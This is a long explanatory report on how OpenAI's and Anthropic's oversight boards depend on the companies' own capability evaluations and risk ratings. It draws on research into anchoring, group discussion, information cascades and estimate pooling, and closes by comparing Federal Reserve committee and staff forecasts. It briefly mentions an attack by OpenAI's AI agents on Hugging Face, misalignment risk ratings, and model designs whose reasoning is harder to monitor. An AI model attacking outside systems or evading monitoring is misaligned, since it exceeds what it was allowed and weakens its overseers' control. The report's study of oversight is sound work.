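# How oversight boards come to rely on an AI company's own capability evaluations

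## What do AI companies' oversight boards decide, and whose numbers do they see?

OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of other companies build the most capable AI models, and before releasing each new model they test it for abilities that could do serious harm. They check, for example, whether it could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, or do enough of a researcher's work to speed up the development of its successors. The company then decides whether to release the model, and with what safeguards. A company that has spent heavily on a model also has commercial reasons to release it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have set up an oversight board, meaning a group with a duty to check the company's risk decisions. At OpenAI this is the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of directors. At Anthropic the board of directors shares the work with the Long-Term Benefit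 Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect part of that board.

Neither company's published rules call for these bodies to test models themselves. The company runs the tests or arranges for someone else to run them, interprets the results, and briefs the board. The board's main source of evidence is therefore the company whose conduct or product it is judging. Committees in other fields also work from a single set of figures. Central bankers who set interest rates, for instance, usually read a forecast from the bank's own staff before they vote, and economists have long studied how much they rely on it.

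### The release of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the results of the safety evaluations before the release, along with the criteria the company had used to judge whether o1 was fit for launch. The full board also reviewed the safety assessment. In the same post, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board.

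Before the evidence reached the committee, an evaluation team had chosen the tasks that would represent a danger, decided how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and scored the results. OpenAI had also brought in outside red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, and published their results with its own in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Someone then had to turn the scores into a judgement about risk, using criteria the company had written. For major releases, the company's leadership then briefs the committee, so executives influence what the members hear and in what order.

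OpenAI's post mainly covers the end of this process, and the account of the earlier steps is based on how such testing generally works. Even so, the committee came in late. Its members could ask why the company had used one criterion and not another, and they may well have done so. The post doesn't mention any such question, any dissent, or any test that the committee itself ordered.

### From a test score to a finding about risk

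A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. This report is mainly concerned with evaluations of abilities that could cause serious harm. A score shows what the model did under the test's conditions, which may be less than it can do. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the model's full ability, for example by giving it tools, rewriting the instructions, or letting it try many times. This is called elicitation. If they do too little of it, a dangerous model can look weak, and a director who reads only the score cannot tell whether the model is weak or was poorly tested.

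In an October 2024 review of its safety policy's first year, kept on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (counting the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). Anthropic had noted the gaps in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's capabilities. That may be right, but it is the company's judgement of its own tests.

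A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another, for the automation of research, is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

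Applying a threshold can take a lot of judgement, as with Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities, and this progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, together they produce a ninefold advance. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold advance (9 × 9). Anthropic warns that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input may not necessarily produce twice the progress.

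The comparison uses two baselines: the rate the company would have expected, and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. No benchmark gives these quantities directly. The July revision adds that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed level, even if Anthropic believed that progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. AI research acceleration, meaning how much faster a company's AI progress runs because AI does part of the research, could therefore be large without crossing the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out an earlier form of this threshold had come to need more subjective assessments than it would like.

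The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the score. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, while the new wording covers AI that can stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic now reports that its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the threshold. The change may be justified, since a threshold that describes the wrong danger is of little use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

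Test results reach a wider readership in condensed form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 opens with a summary that draws one overall conclusion from a set of evaluations on weapons, automated research and misalignment: the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic has promised one every three to six months, covering the dangers it considered, the evidence on each model, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The first, issued in February 2026, runs to more than a hundred pages, including one wholly redacted appendix, and sums up the risk from each danger in a phrase such as "very low".

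Such a phrase can be no more reliable than the list of things its authors thought to examine. The August 2026 risk report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with the models and rate them. The Next Web reports that some 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The February report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", rather than the "very low" it published at the time.

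The company found no clearly concerning misuse when it went back through the transcripts, and it thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. The episode is still awkward for the board and the trust, because anyone there who relied on February's rating relied on one that the company later corrected, and even a close reading of the February report would not have revealed the omission.

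### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Together with the full board, the committee oversees model launches and can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns. It also approves the framework of risk assessments and success criteria that OpenAI uses to decide on launches, so it has some influence over how models are judged as well as whether they are released.

The committee's information comes largely from management. OpenAI promised briefings by company leadership on the safety evaluations for major releases, regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and reports on monitoring after release. The committee was also to have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams, who can raise doubts that get left out when findings are summarized for people higher up.

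OpenAI wrote in a 2024 post that it was developing collaborations with third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test a company's models or review its risk claims) and had reached research agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes. The partner in each case was the company, and the post gives the committee no separate right to commission tests and no budget for them. A committee that can delay a launch can presumably require further testing before it consents, but the company would still choose the tester and write the brief unless the committee insisted otherwise.

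In 2024 the committee's members were Zico Kolter, its chair and the director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on making AI systems do what people intend, joined the committee and the board of the OpenAI nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He called these subjective beliefs and did not claim to have derived them from a model. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

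A committee that works from someone else's figures benefits from a member with his own view. Christiano can ask how much elicitation went into a test, and he published a figure of his own before his first briefing as a member. If the company ran five evaluations and should have run a sixth, he may notice the gap, but his expertise cannot supply the missing result. He advised others to judge OpenAI, and all AI developers, by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

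A month later, the channel from safety staff to the committee came into dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they put their case to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies at the company, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in the investigation of that summer's attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Wang had co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had worked on evaluations of whether models behave as intended.

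The three deny leaking information to the press about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They say their dealings with outside organisations were within their jobs and the norms of the time, although the company was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had access to an executive's mailbox for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked for that access to be removed, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported this within minutes. The letter also mentions an allegation about the sharing of a board-level memo. The three say nobody at OpenAI ever raised this allegation with them.

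The letter presents OpenAI's side only as allegations and rumours that its authors reject, so it cannot settle whether the dismissals were fair. It is better evidence of how information reached the board. Balesni describes discussing his work with board members and senior executives, so at least some safety staff spoke to the board directly and not only through management briefings. Korbak and his co-authors fear that former colleagues will now keep quiet, both inside the company and with outside safety organisations. If they are right, the committee will rely more on the leadership's account because it will hear fewer others. The three also ask OpenAI to keep its September promise of embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work with access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents.

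### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it does this through a special class of stock, and the number of directors it can elect and remove grew as the company passed certain dates and funding milestones. The trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the arrangement is meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

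In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, which details how its directors are chosen. The board has seven seats, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports. The trust fills three directly, and other shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority of the votes, fill another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, who may cast the deciding vote, but the appointment needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets this structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. A critical column in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), adds that people who buy the shares will have no say in how the company is run. Replacing directors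 is a slow way to influence a decision about one model, so the trust's influence over such a decision depends more on what it learns and when.

In the process Anthropic describes, the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, comment on weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the trust, along with their decisions and the internal comments.

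The board and the trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The exception involves what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, in which it argues that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This rule gives them a vote where the company's reasoning is most open to abuse, but they depend on the company's own analysis to see whether the argument played a major role.

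Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports from staff that the company may have broken its policy, and prompt notice of any that prove well founded and involve a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The trust gets regular briefings on training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound. The board also no longer approves evaluations in advance. The policy relied on evaluations specified in advance until October 2024, when Anthropic dropped them, explaining that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

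Since 29 April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the full report except for what the law requires or allows the company to withhold. They assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they identify where they disagree. Without a request from the trust, a full review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to assess the conclusion.

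Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The trustees can therefore have the company's rating for a month before they read an independent opinion on it. Anthropic intends to work towards having the outside review come first, and may later require it.

The trust had not used its power by the time of the August 2026 report, as The Next Web and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, both noted. Thezvi wrote that in the trustees' place he would ask for a review next time at the latest. The trust had held the power for less than four months, and the trustees may have found their briefings sufficient. Still, the August report raised the rating for misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also contained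 the correction about the unfiltered platforms, which was a fair reason to want a second opinion.

In late October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reported on a more recent outside review, in which METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. This does not mean that the trust has exercised its right, because Anthropic can work with reviewers on its own initiative. METR had already examined one section of the February report with the help of non-public material from the company, according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

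A single rating can also hide a disagreement. Before publication, Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the August draft. The model returned a review after 24 minutes, which Anthropic published and called fair. According to the review, one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The Next Web reported another detail from the review, that senior people had argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating. The board and the trust receive the internal comments along with the report, so they may well have learned of the dispute, but members who read only the conclusion would have seen just the "low" rating.

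The trust has also added expertise, though of a different kind from OpenAI's. In July 2026 it appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and has since reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He joined Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, with a fifth trustee to follow, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. thezvi thinks the trust looks well suited to governance but not to AI safety. That is a fair concern about who will spot a badly designed evaluation, but a former central banker has long experience of making decisions based on other people's forecasts.

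### Anchoring, deference and dependence

When a board ends up close to the company's estimate, there are several possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Anchoring happens when a number people have already seen influences their later judgement more than its value as evidence justifies. Suppose a trustee reads that a risk is "very low", then learns of a flaw in the safeguards and raises her estimate to "low". If she had learned of the flaw first, she would have said "moderate", although the facts are the same.

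Deference means giving someone else's estimate great weight because it is more accurate than one's own. For example, a retired general on a safety committee might accept the biologists' estimate of what a model can do in a laboratory, because they have usually been right about such things and he has no training in the subject. This is reasonable as long as the biologists really are more accurate.

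Dependence means relying on an estimate because no other is available. For example, a committee might have to decide on Friday when only the company has tested the model. The members may seriously doubt the company's tests and still have to rely on them.

A little arithmetic makes the difference more exact. Say that a board member thinks there is a 30% chance that a model gives real help to novice weapon-makers, while the company says 10%. If neither estimate leans systematically to one side and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to put on the company's figure is

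w = V(member) / (V(member) + V(company))

where V is the variance of each party's error, that is, the average of its square. If the company's variance is half the member's, w is two thirds, and the member should settle at about 17%. To go that far is deference. If she settles at 12% instead, she has put a weight of 0.9 on the company's figure, and the excess over two thirds is the sort of thing that anchoring produces. If she has no estimate of her own, w is 1 whatever the quality of the company's figure, and that is dependence.

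An observer who sees only the 12% cannot tell which of these has happened. It would also be a reasonable answer from a member who believed that the company's variance was one ninth of her own. The calculation also assumes that the company's errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, which is generous because the company has a product to sell.

Even less is public about how the actual boards deliberate. Companies publish policies, ratings and members' names, but not what each member believed before and after a briefing. Dependence is partly visible in the written rules, which specify who prepares the evidence and who receives it. Members probably defer to an evaluation team when they lack the technical training to question its work. Anchoring is inferred from the order in which members see the figures and from research on other groups, and no outsider has observed it on these boards.

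## How does one estimate come to dominate a group's judgement?

The evidence on how one estimate comes to dominate a group is from settings other than AI companies. Psychologists have studied how seeing a number sways people, including judges and estate agents, and how small groups share what they know. Economists have worked out what can happen when people give their opinions in turn. Most of the experiments involve people working alone or strangers who meet for an hour or so, unlike the members of a standing board of experts.

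An estimate can also dominate because it is the best one available. Statistics provides a way to calculate how much weight to give it, but even when seven people each give it exactly that weight, the average of their views can still give it far too much.

### Anchoring

In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked for an estimate of the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Researchers often measure the effect by dividing the gap between the answers by the gap between the starting numbers. Here that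 gives 20/55, or 36%, where 0% would mean that people ignored the wheel and 100% that they copied it.

People can supply the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted the result upward too little.

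Because neither task resembles anyone's job, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) asked estate agents, as well as students, to tour a house and appraise it, and varied the listing price they were shown. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw the lowest price, $119,900, valued the house at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw the highest, $149,900, valued it at $128,754. The difference between these valuations was 49% of the difference between the listing prices, a ratio called the anchoring index. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reported a later experiment in which the index for agents was 67%. However, a listing price usually carries some information, because sellers tend to take advice before setting one. Agents who moved towards it may have been deferring to someone they assumed had researched the price.

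*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports that numbers presented as random influenced lawyers' sentencing decisions. According to Englich's account in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences. In a further experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same two numbers. The number still affected their sentences, although 79% said it was irrelevant to their decision.

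These experiments were small, with 39 and 52 participants. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues put the differences at 0.71 and 0.80 standard deviations. These are large effects, but the margins of error run from close to zero to well over one. They also pooled 29 legal studies with a total of 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. The judgements of people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one differed by 0.91 standard deviations, or 0.62 after correcting for the tendency of studies with weak results to go unpublished. The numbers affected professionals slightly less than lay people, but the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Englich reports that experienced judges in her studies were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their answers.

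Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated several classic experiments with more than 6,000 people and found strong anchoring, although they supplied the starting numbers instead of spinning a wheel. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, found it among more than 600 trial judges in three countries who were given hypothetical cases. Some variants have replicated less well. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* records a failed replication of the claim that numbers can anchor people who do not consciously see them. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

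The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results. The overall effect is large, about 0.8 standard deviations between high and low anchors, and it stays large after correction for unpublished work. But it shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is random or when people have an incentive to be accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the wheel and dice experiments. A company's risk rating is neither random nor irrelevant, so this limit may matter little for a board. However, the more an anchor resembles real evidence, the more reasonable it is for people to move towards it, and the harder it is to tell how much of the movement is a mistake.

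Psychologists also disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. The selective accessibility account holds that people first consider whether the number could be right, which brings to mind facts that support it. A trustee who has just read "very low" would then recall the reassuring test results more easily than the worrying ones. Scale distortion theory holds that the number changes how people use the answer scale but not what they believe, so two trustees who see the same danger might write down different ratings. Bystranowski and colleagues think the evidence favours neither selective accessibility nor scale distortion. If scale distortion is right, a board might avoid the effect by discussing the danger in words, but this would not work if selective accessibility is right.

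An estimate also influences people whose job is to disagree with it. According to Englich, defence lawyers move their own recommendation towards the prosecutor's demand without noticing. A board member who takes on the role of critic after reading the company's rating could move towards that rating in the same way.

Anchoring can lead people to underestimate a risk that has many possible sources. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a nuclear reactor, which malfunctions if any essential component fails. People who start from the small chance of each failure tend to underestimate the chance that the reactor malfunctions. Suppose a risk report covers ten independent ways a model could cause serious harm and rates each at 2%. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but a reader who has just seen ten figures of 2% is likely to guess lower.

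Anchoring plausibly affects individual members of an expert board, because researchers have found it in experienced professionals working in their own field. The evidence that it affects the board as a whole is weaker. Most of the experiments had people judge an invented case in one sitting and give a number, whereas an oversight board may take weeks and often has to choose between yes and no. Englich reports that studies of real court files show judges closely following prosecutors' sentencing requests, but both may be responding to the seriousness of the crime.

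### What groups talk about

People on a board know different things, and discussion does not always bring that knowledge together. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. One candidate had more good qualities than the others, and 83% of the groups chose him when every student had read the full descriptions. In other groups, the researchers divided his good points among the members, so that each saw only some of them and he looked worse than a rival. Only 18% of these groups chose him, although the members together had all the facts they needed to identify him as the best candidate. Psychologists call this distribution of information a hidden profile.

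Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each member has a chance p of mentioning any fact she knows, and n members know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each board member independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to only one member has a 30% chance of coming up, while one known to all seven has a 92% chance. The company's headline rating is the one thing everybody has read, so it will almost certainly come up, probably several times. What a retired general knows about how people improvise weapons in the field may never come up. Habit and politeness widen this gap, since people enjoy hearing others confirm what they already know, and members who arrive with the same preference have little reason to keep talking.

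*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. There is some evidence from professionals too. *Diagnosing Groups* (Larson and colleagues, 1996) studied hospital teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student, who each saw a different version of a patient interview. When the teams met to make a diagnosis, they were more likely to discuss what all three had seen than what only some had seen, and they discussed it earlier.

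Expert boards probably also tend to dwell on information that all their members already share, but how much this harms their judgement is unknown. Stasser and Titus designed their experiment so that pooling the facts held by individual members would change the group's answer. On an oversight board, pooling might not change the answer. If members know little about a model beyond what the company has told all of them, discussion has no hidden profile to uncover, and the board depends on the company for its facts however well it runs its meetings.

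### Speaking in turn

Board members often speak in turn, so each hears what earlier speakers think. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) showed how this can lead sensible people to ignore what they themselves know.

Suppose a board must decide whether a model is safe to release, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. Each member has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and members announce their votes one after another without giving reasons. The first member follows her evidence. The second does the same, because even if his evidence contradicts her vote, the two cancel out and he may as well follow his own. If both vote for release, a third member whose evidence favours holding can infer two pieces of evidence for release and has only one against, so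 she votes for release. She would have voted that way whatever her evidence, so the fourth member learns nothing from her vote. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position she was and also vote for release, a pattern called an information cascade.

If each member alone has a 30% chance of being wrong, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two are both wrong and everyone else follows them. A bad cascade can also start later, after an early split. In total, a board of seven that votes in turn reaches the wrong answer about 17% of the time, compared with 13% if the members vote by secret ballot and the majority wins. With fifteen members, the figures are 16% and 5%, because the extra members make the secret ballot more accurate but add almost nothing when the board votes in turn.

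A well-informed first speaker can make this worse, as Bikhchandani and his co-authors recognised. Suppose that before anyone votes, the company's safety team gives its own view, which is right 80% of the time. The odds in favour of its answer are 4 to 1, while a member whose evidence points the other way has odds of only 7 to 3 on her side, so she should follow the team. Every member after her should do the same, and no vote reveals what a member knew. The board is then right 80% of the time, as often as the team alone. If the seven members had shared their evidence and weighed it properly along with the team's view, they would have been right 91% of the time.

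The argument assumes that members hear each other's votes but not their reasons, and that they choose among only a few options. If each member gives a probability instead, a careful listener can work out roughly what evidence lies behind it, so the group doesn't lose that information. A chair who asks "are we content with 'low'?" is therefore more likely to start a cascade than one who asks each member for a probability.

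Cascades occur in laboratory experiments. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students take turns guessing which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where the earlier guesses could have produced one. But people follow others less than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker combined thirteen such experiments in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (2010) and found that participants generally went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. In *Information Cascades* (2007), Jonathan Alevy, Michael Haigh and John List ran a similar game and found that traders from the Chicago Board of Trade were better than students at judging how informative the earlier choices were.

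That is mildly encouraging for expert boards, but the evidence still comes from games with urns. Members of a real board can interrupt, ask for reasons and change their minds, and no one has tested how often they fall into a cascade anyway. The risk seems greatest when the meeting is short and the person who prepared the estimate speaks first.

### The question, the unit and the default

Whoever supplies a number usually also decides what it measures. This would give the supplier influence even if the board's members were immune to anchoring and spoke in an order that didn't bias their judgement.

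The choice of unit alone can matter. Judges tested by Rachlinski and colleagues gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. A company reporting a risk can similarly give the figure per year or per model, and as a total or as an addition to the risk from competitors' models. Each of these figures may be accurate, but a board that sees only one may react differently than it would to another.

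Limits set in advance can have the opposite of their intended effect. Legislatures cap damages to hold awards down, but in experiments that Englich reviews, a cap sometimes raised awards because people took it as a starting point. A capability threshold could work similarly, although nobody has tested this. A model may look safe because it falls well short of the threshold, even if the threshold is in the wrong place. The company also initially decides how the threshold is worded. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, it changed what counted as crossing the threshold without any score having to change.

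The default, meaning what happens if the board says no, also affects how close the outcome is to what the board wants. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. For example, a board might want four more weeks of testing and regard a week too many as just as bad as a week too few. The company proposes immediate release. If refusal would mean a twelve-week halt, the board must choose between eight weeks too many and four too few, so it accepts the release. If refusal would mean a five-week delay, which is only one week too many, the company would have to offer at least three weeks of testing to win the vote.

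This result does not depend on an error of judgement, so expertise would not obviously protect against it. It does require that the board cannot make its own proposal. OpenAI's committee can delay a release, which leaves room for bargaining over the delay's length. It is not publicly known whether management presents the choice that way.

### When heavy reliance is right

Boards often have good reason to rely on the staff's number. The staff of a central bank, or the safety team of an AI company, have more time and data than any board member and are usually more accurate. Boards still have to decide how much weight to give the staff's estimate because of that accuracy.

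The earlier formula for weighing a member's estimate against the company's comes from making the combined error as small as possible. On the same assumptions, with a weight of w on the staff estimate, and V(s) and V(m) for the variances of the staff's and the member's errors, the variance of the combination is

w²V(s) + (1 − w)²V(m)

The variance of the combined estimate is smallest when wV(s) = (1 − w)V(m), so each estimate's weight should be proportional to one over its variance, which statisticians call its precision. For any number of independent estimates, each weight should be the estimate's precision divided by the sum of all the precisions.

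Now let the staff estimate have an error with a standard deviation of 1. Seven members each hold independent information with a standard deviation of 3. The variances are 1 and 9, so the precisions are 1 and 1/9. Each member should give the staff estimate a weight of 1/(1 + 1/9), or 90%, and keep 10% for what she knows herself. Suppose that all seven do exactly this, and the board takes the average of their views. The average also gives the staff 90%, and its mean squared error is

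0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9/7 = 0.82

The board could have done much better by pooling the information directly. The total precision is 1 + 7/9, or 16/9. The staff's share of that is 9/16, or 56%, and the mean squared error is one over the total precision, 0.56. (The last two figures match only because the staff's variance happens to be 1.)

The average gives the staff estimate too much weight because every member has already included it in her view. Averaging seven such views counts that estimate seven times but each member's own information only once, so the final weight on each member's information is 1.4% when it should be 6.25%. The mean of the members' private information is almost as precise as the staff estimate, with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

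A close consensus can hide strong disagreement in the evidence. Suppose the staff estimate is 10, and members give it 90% of the weight and their own private information 10%. If the members' views average 10.2, their private information must average 12, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2. The best pooled estimate is then about 10.9, but a chair might see the 10.2 and conclude that the board has confirmed the staff estimate.

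The difference matters most when the staff estimate is biased. If it is too low by 1, the average of the members' views is too low by 0.9, and the pooled estimate is still too low by 0.56. Adding the squares of these biases raises the mean squared error to 1.63 for the average and 0.88 for the pooled estimate.

The loss in this example happens when the board combines its members' views. The members made no mistakes, since none was anchored and each deferred to the staff by the right amount, so training them to resist anchoring would not help.

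### When members know the same things

The example assumes that the seven members' errors are unrelated. Real board members read the same newspapers and often the same research, so they tend to err in the same direction. If the correlation between any two members' errors is r, the variance of their average is 9(1 + 6r)/7 instead of 9/7, and the case for listening to them weakens quickly as r rises.

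The members' information may also come partly from the staff. In one row of the table below, each member's error is half the staff's error plus independent noise. In another, each member's own information is only an imperfect memory of the staff's estimate. In every row, the standard deviations are still 1 and 3, and the members weigh the two sources correctly.

| Members' information | Staff's weight in the best pool | Mean squared error of the best pool | Mean squared error of the average view |
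|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Errors correlated at 0.2 | 74% | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Errors correlated at 0.5 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Half of the staff's error inherited | 67% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| A noisy copy of the staff estimate | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, pooling adds little, and a board that gives the staff nearly all the weight is close to right. When members inherit half of the staff's error, the best pool gives the staff only 67% of the weight. But if members also inherit half of any staff bias, 83% of that bias still reaches the pooled estimate, because some of it comes through the members' estimates.

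The last row is the most worrying for an AI company's board. Members who have learned about a model from the company's briefings may feel that their opinions are their own, but these opinions will mostly agree with the company's figure, and the agreement adds no evidence. If the board mistook the seven copies for independent information and gave the staff's estimate only 56% of the weight, its mean squared error would rise to 1.22, worse than if it had adopted the company's number. Tversky and Kahneman observed half a century ago that people feel more confident when their sources agree, although overlapping sources produce less accurate predictions than independent ones.

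To apply any of this, a board would need to know the error variances and the correlations, which people usually estimate by comparing past estimates with what actually happened. Inflation forecasts can be checked within a year or two, so economists can measure whether Federal Reserve policymakers add anything to their staff's numbers. An estimate that a model poses a "low" risk of helping someone build a weapon may never be checked against an outcome, and without a record of past accuracy, a board cannot tell whether to give the company's figure 90% of the weight or half of it.

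## Do Federal Reserve policymakers improve on their staff's forecast?

Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecast inflation, unemployment and economic growth for the committee that sets interest rates (the FOMC). The committee's members also publish their own forecasts, so economists can compare both with what happened. Romer and Romer (2008) concluded in the best-known comparison, *The FOMC versus the Staff*, that the members would have predicted inflation better by copying the staff. Other economists have since disputed the statistics, questioned the purpose of the members' forecasts, and found circumstances in which those forecasts added useful information.

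### The committee and the staff forecast

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets roughly every six weeks. At full strength, it brings together the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Twelve of these nineteen participants vote. The governors rely on the Board's economists, while each president also has a research staff at his or her own bank.

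About a week before each meeting, the Board's staff complete a detailed forecast for the members. It was long called the Greenbook, after the colour of its cover, and later the Tealbook. Hundreds of professionals contribute to it, many of them specialists in one part of the economy. The Fed keeps each forecast confidential for five years.

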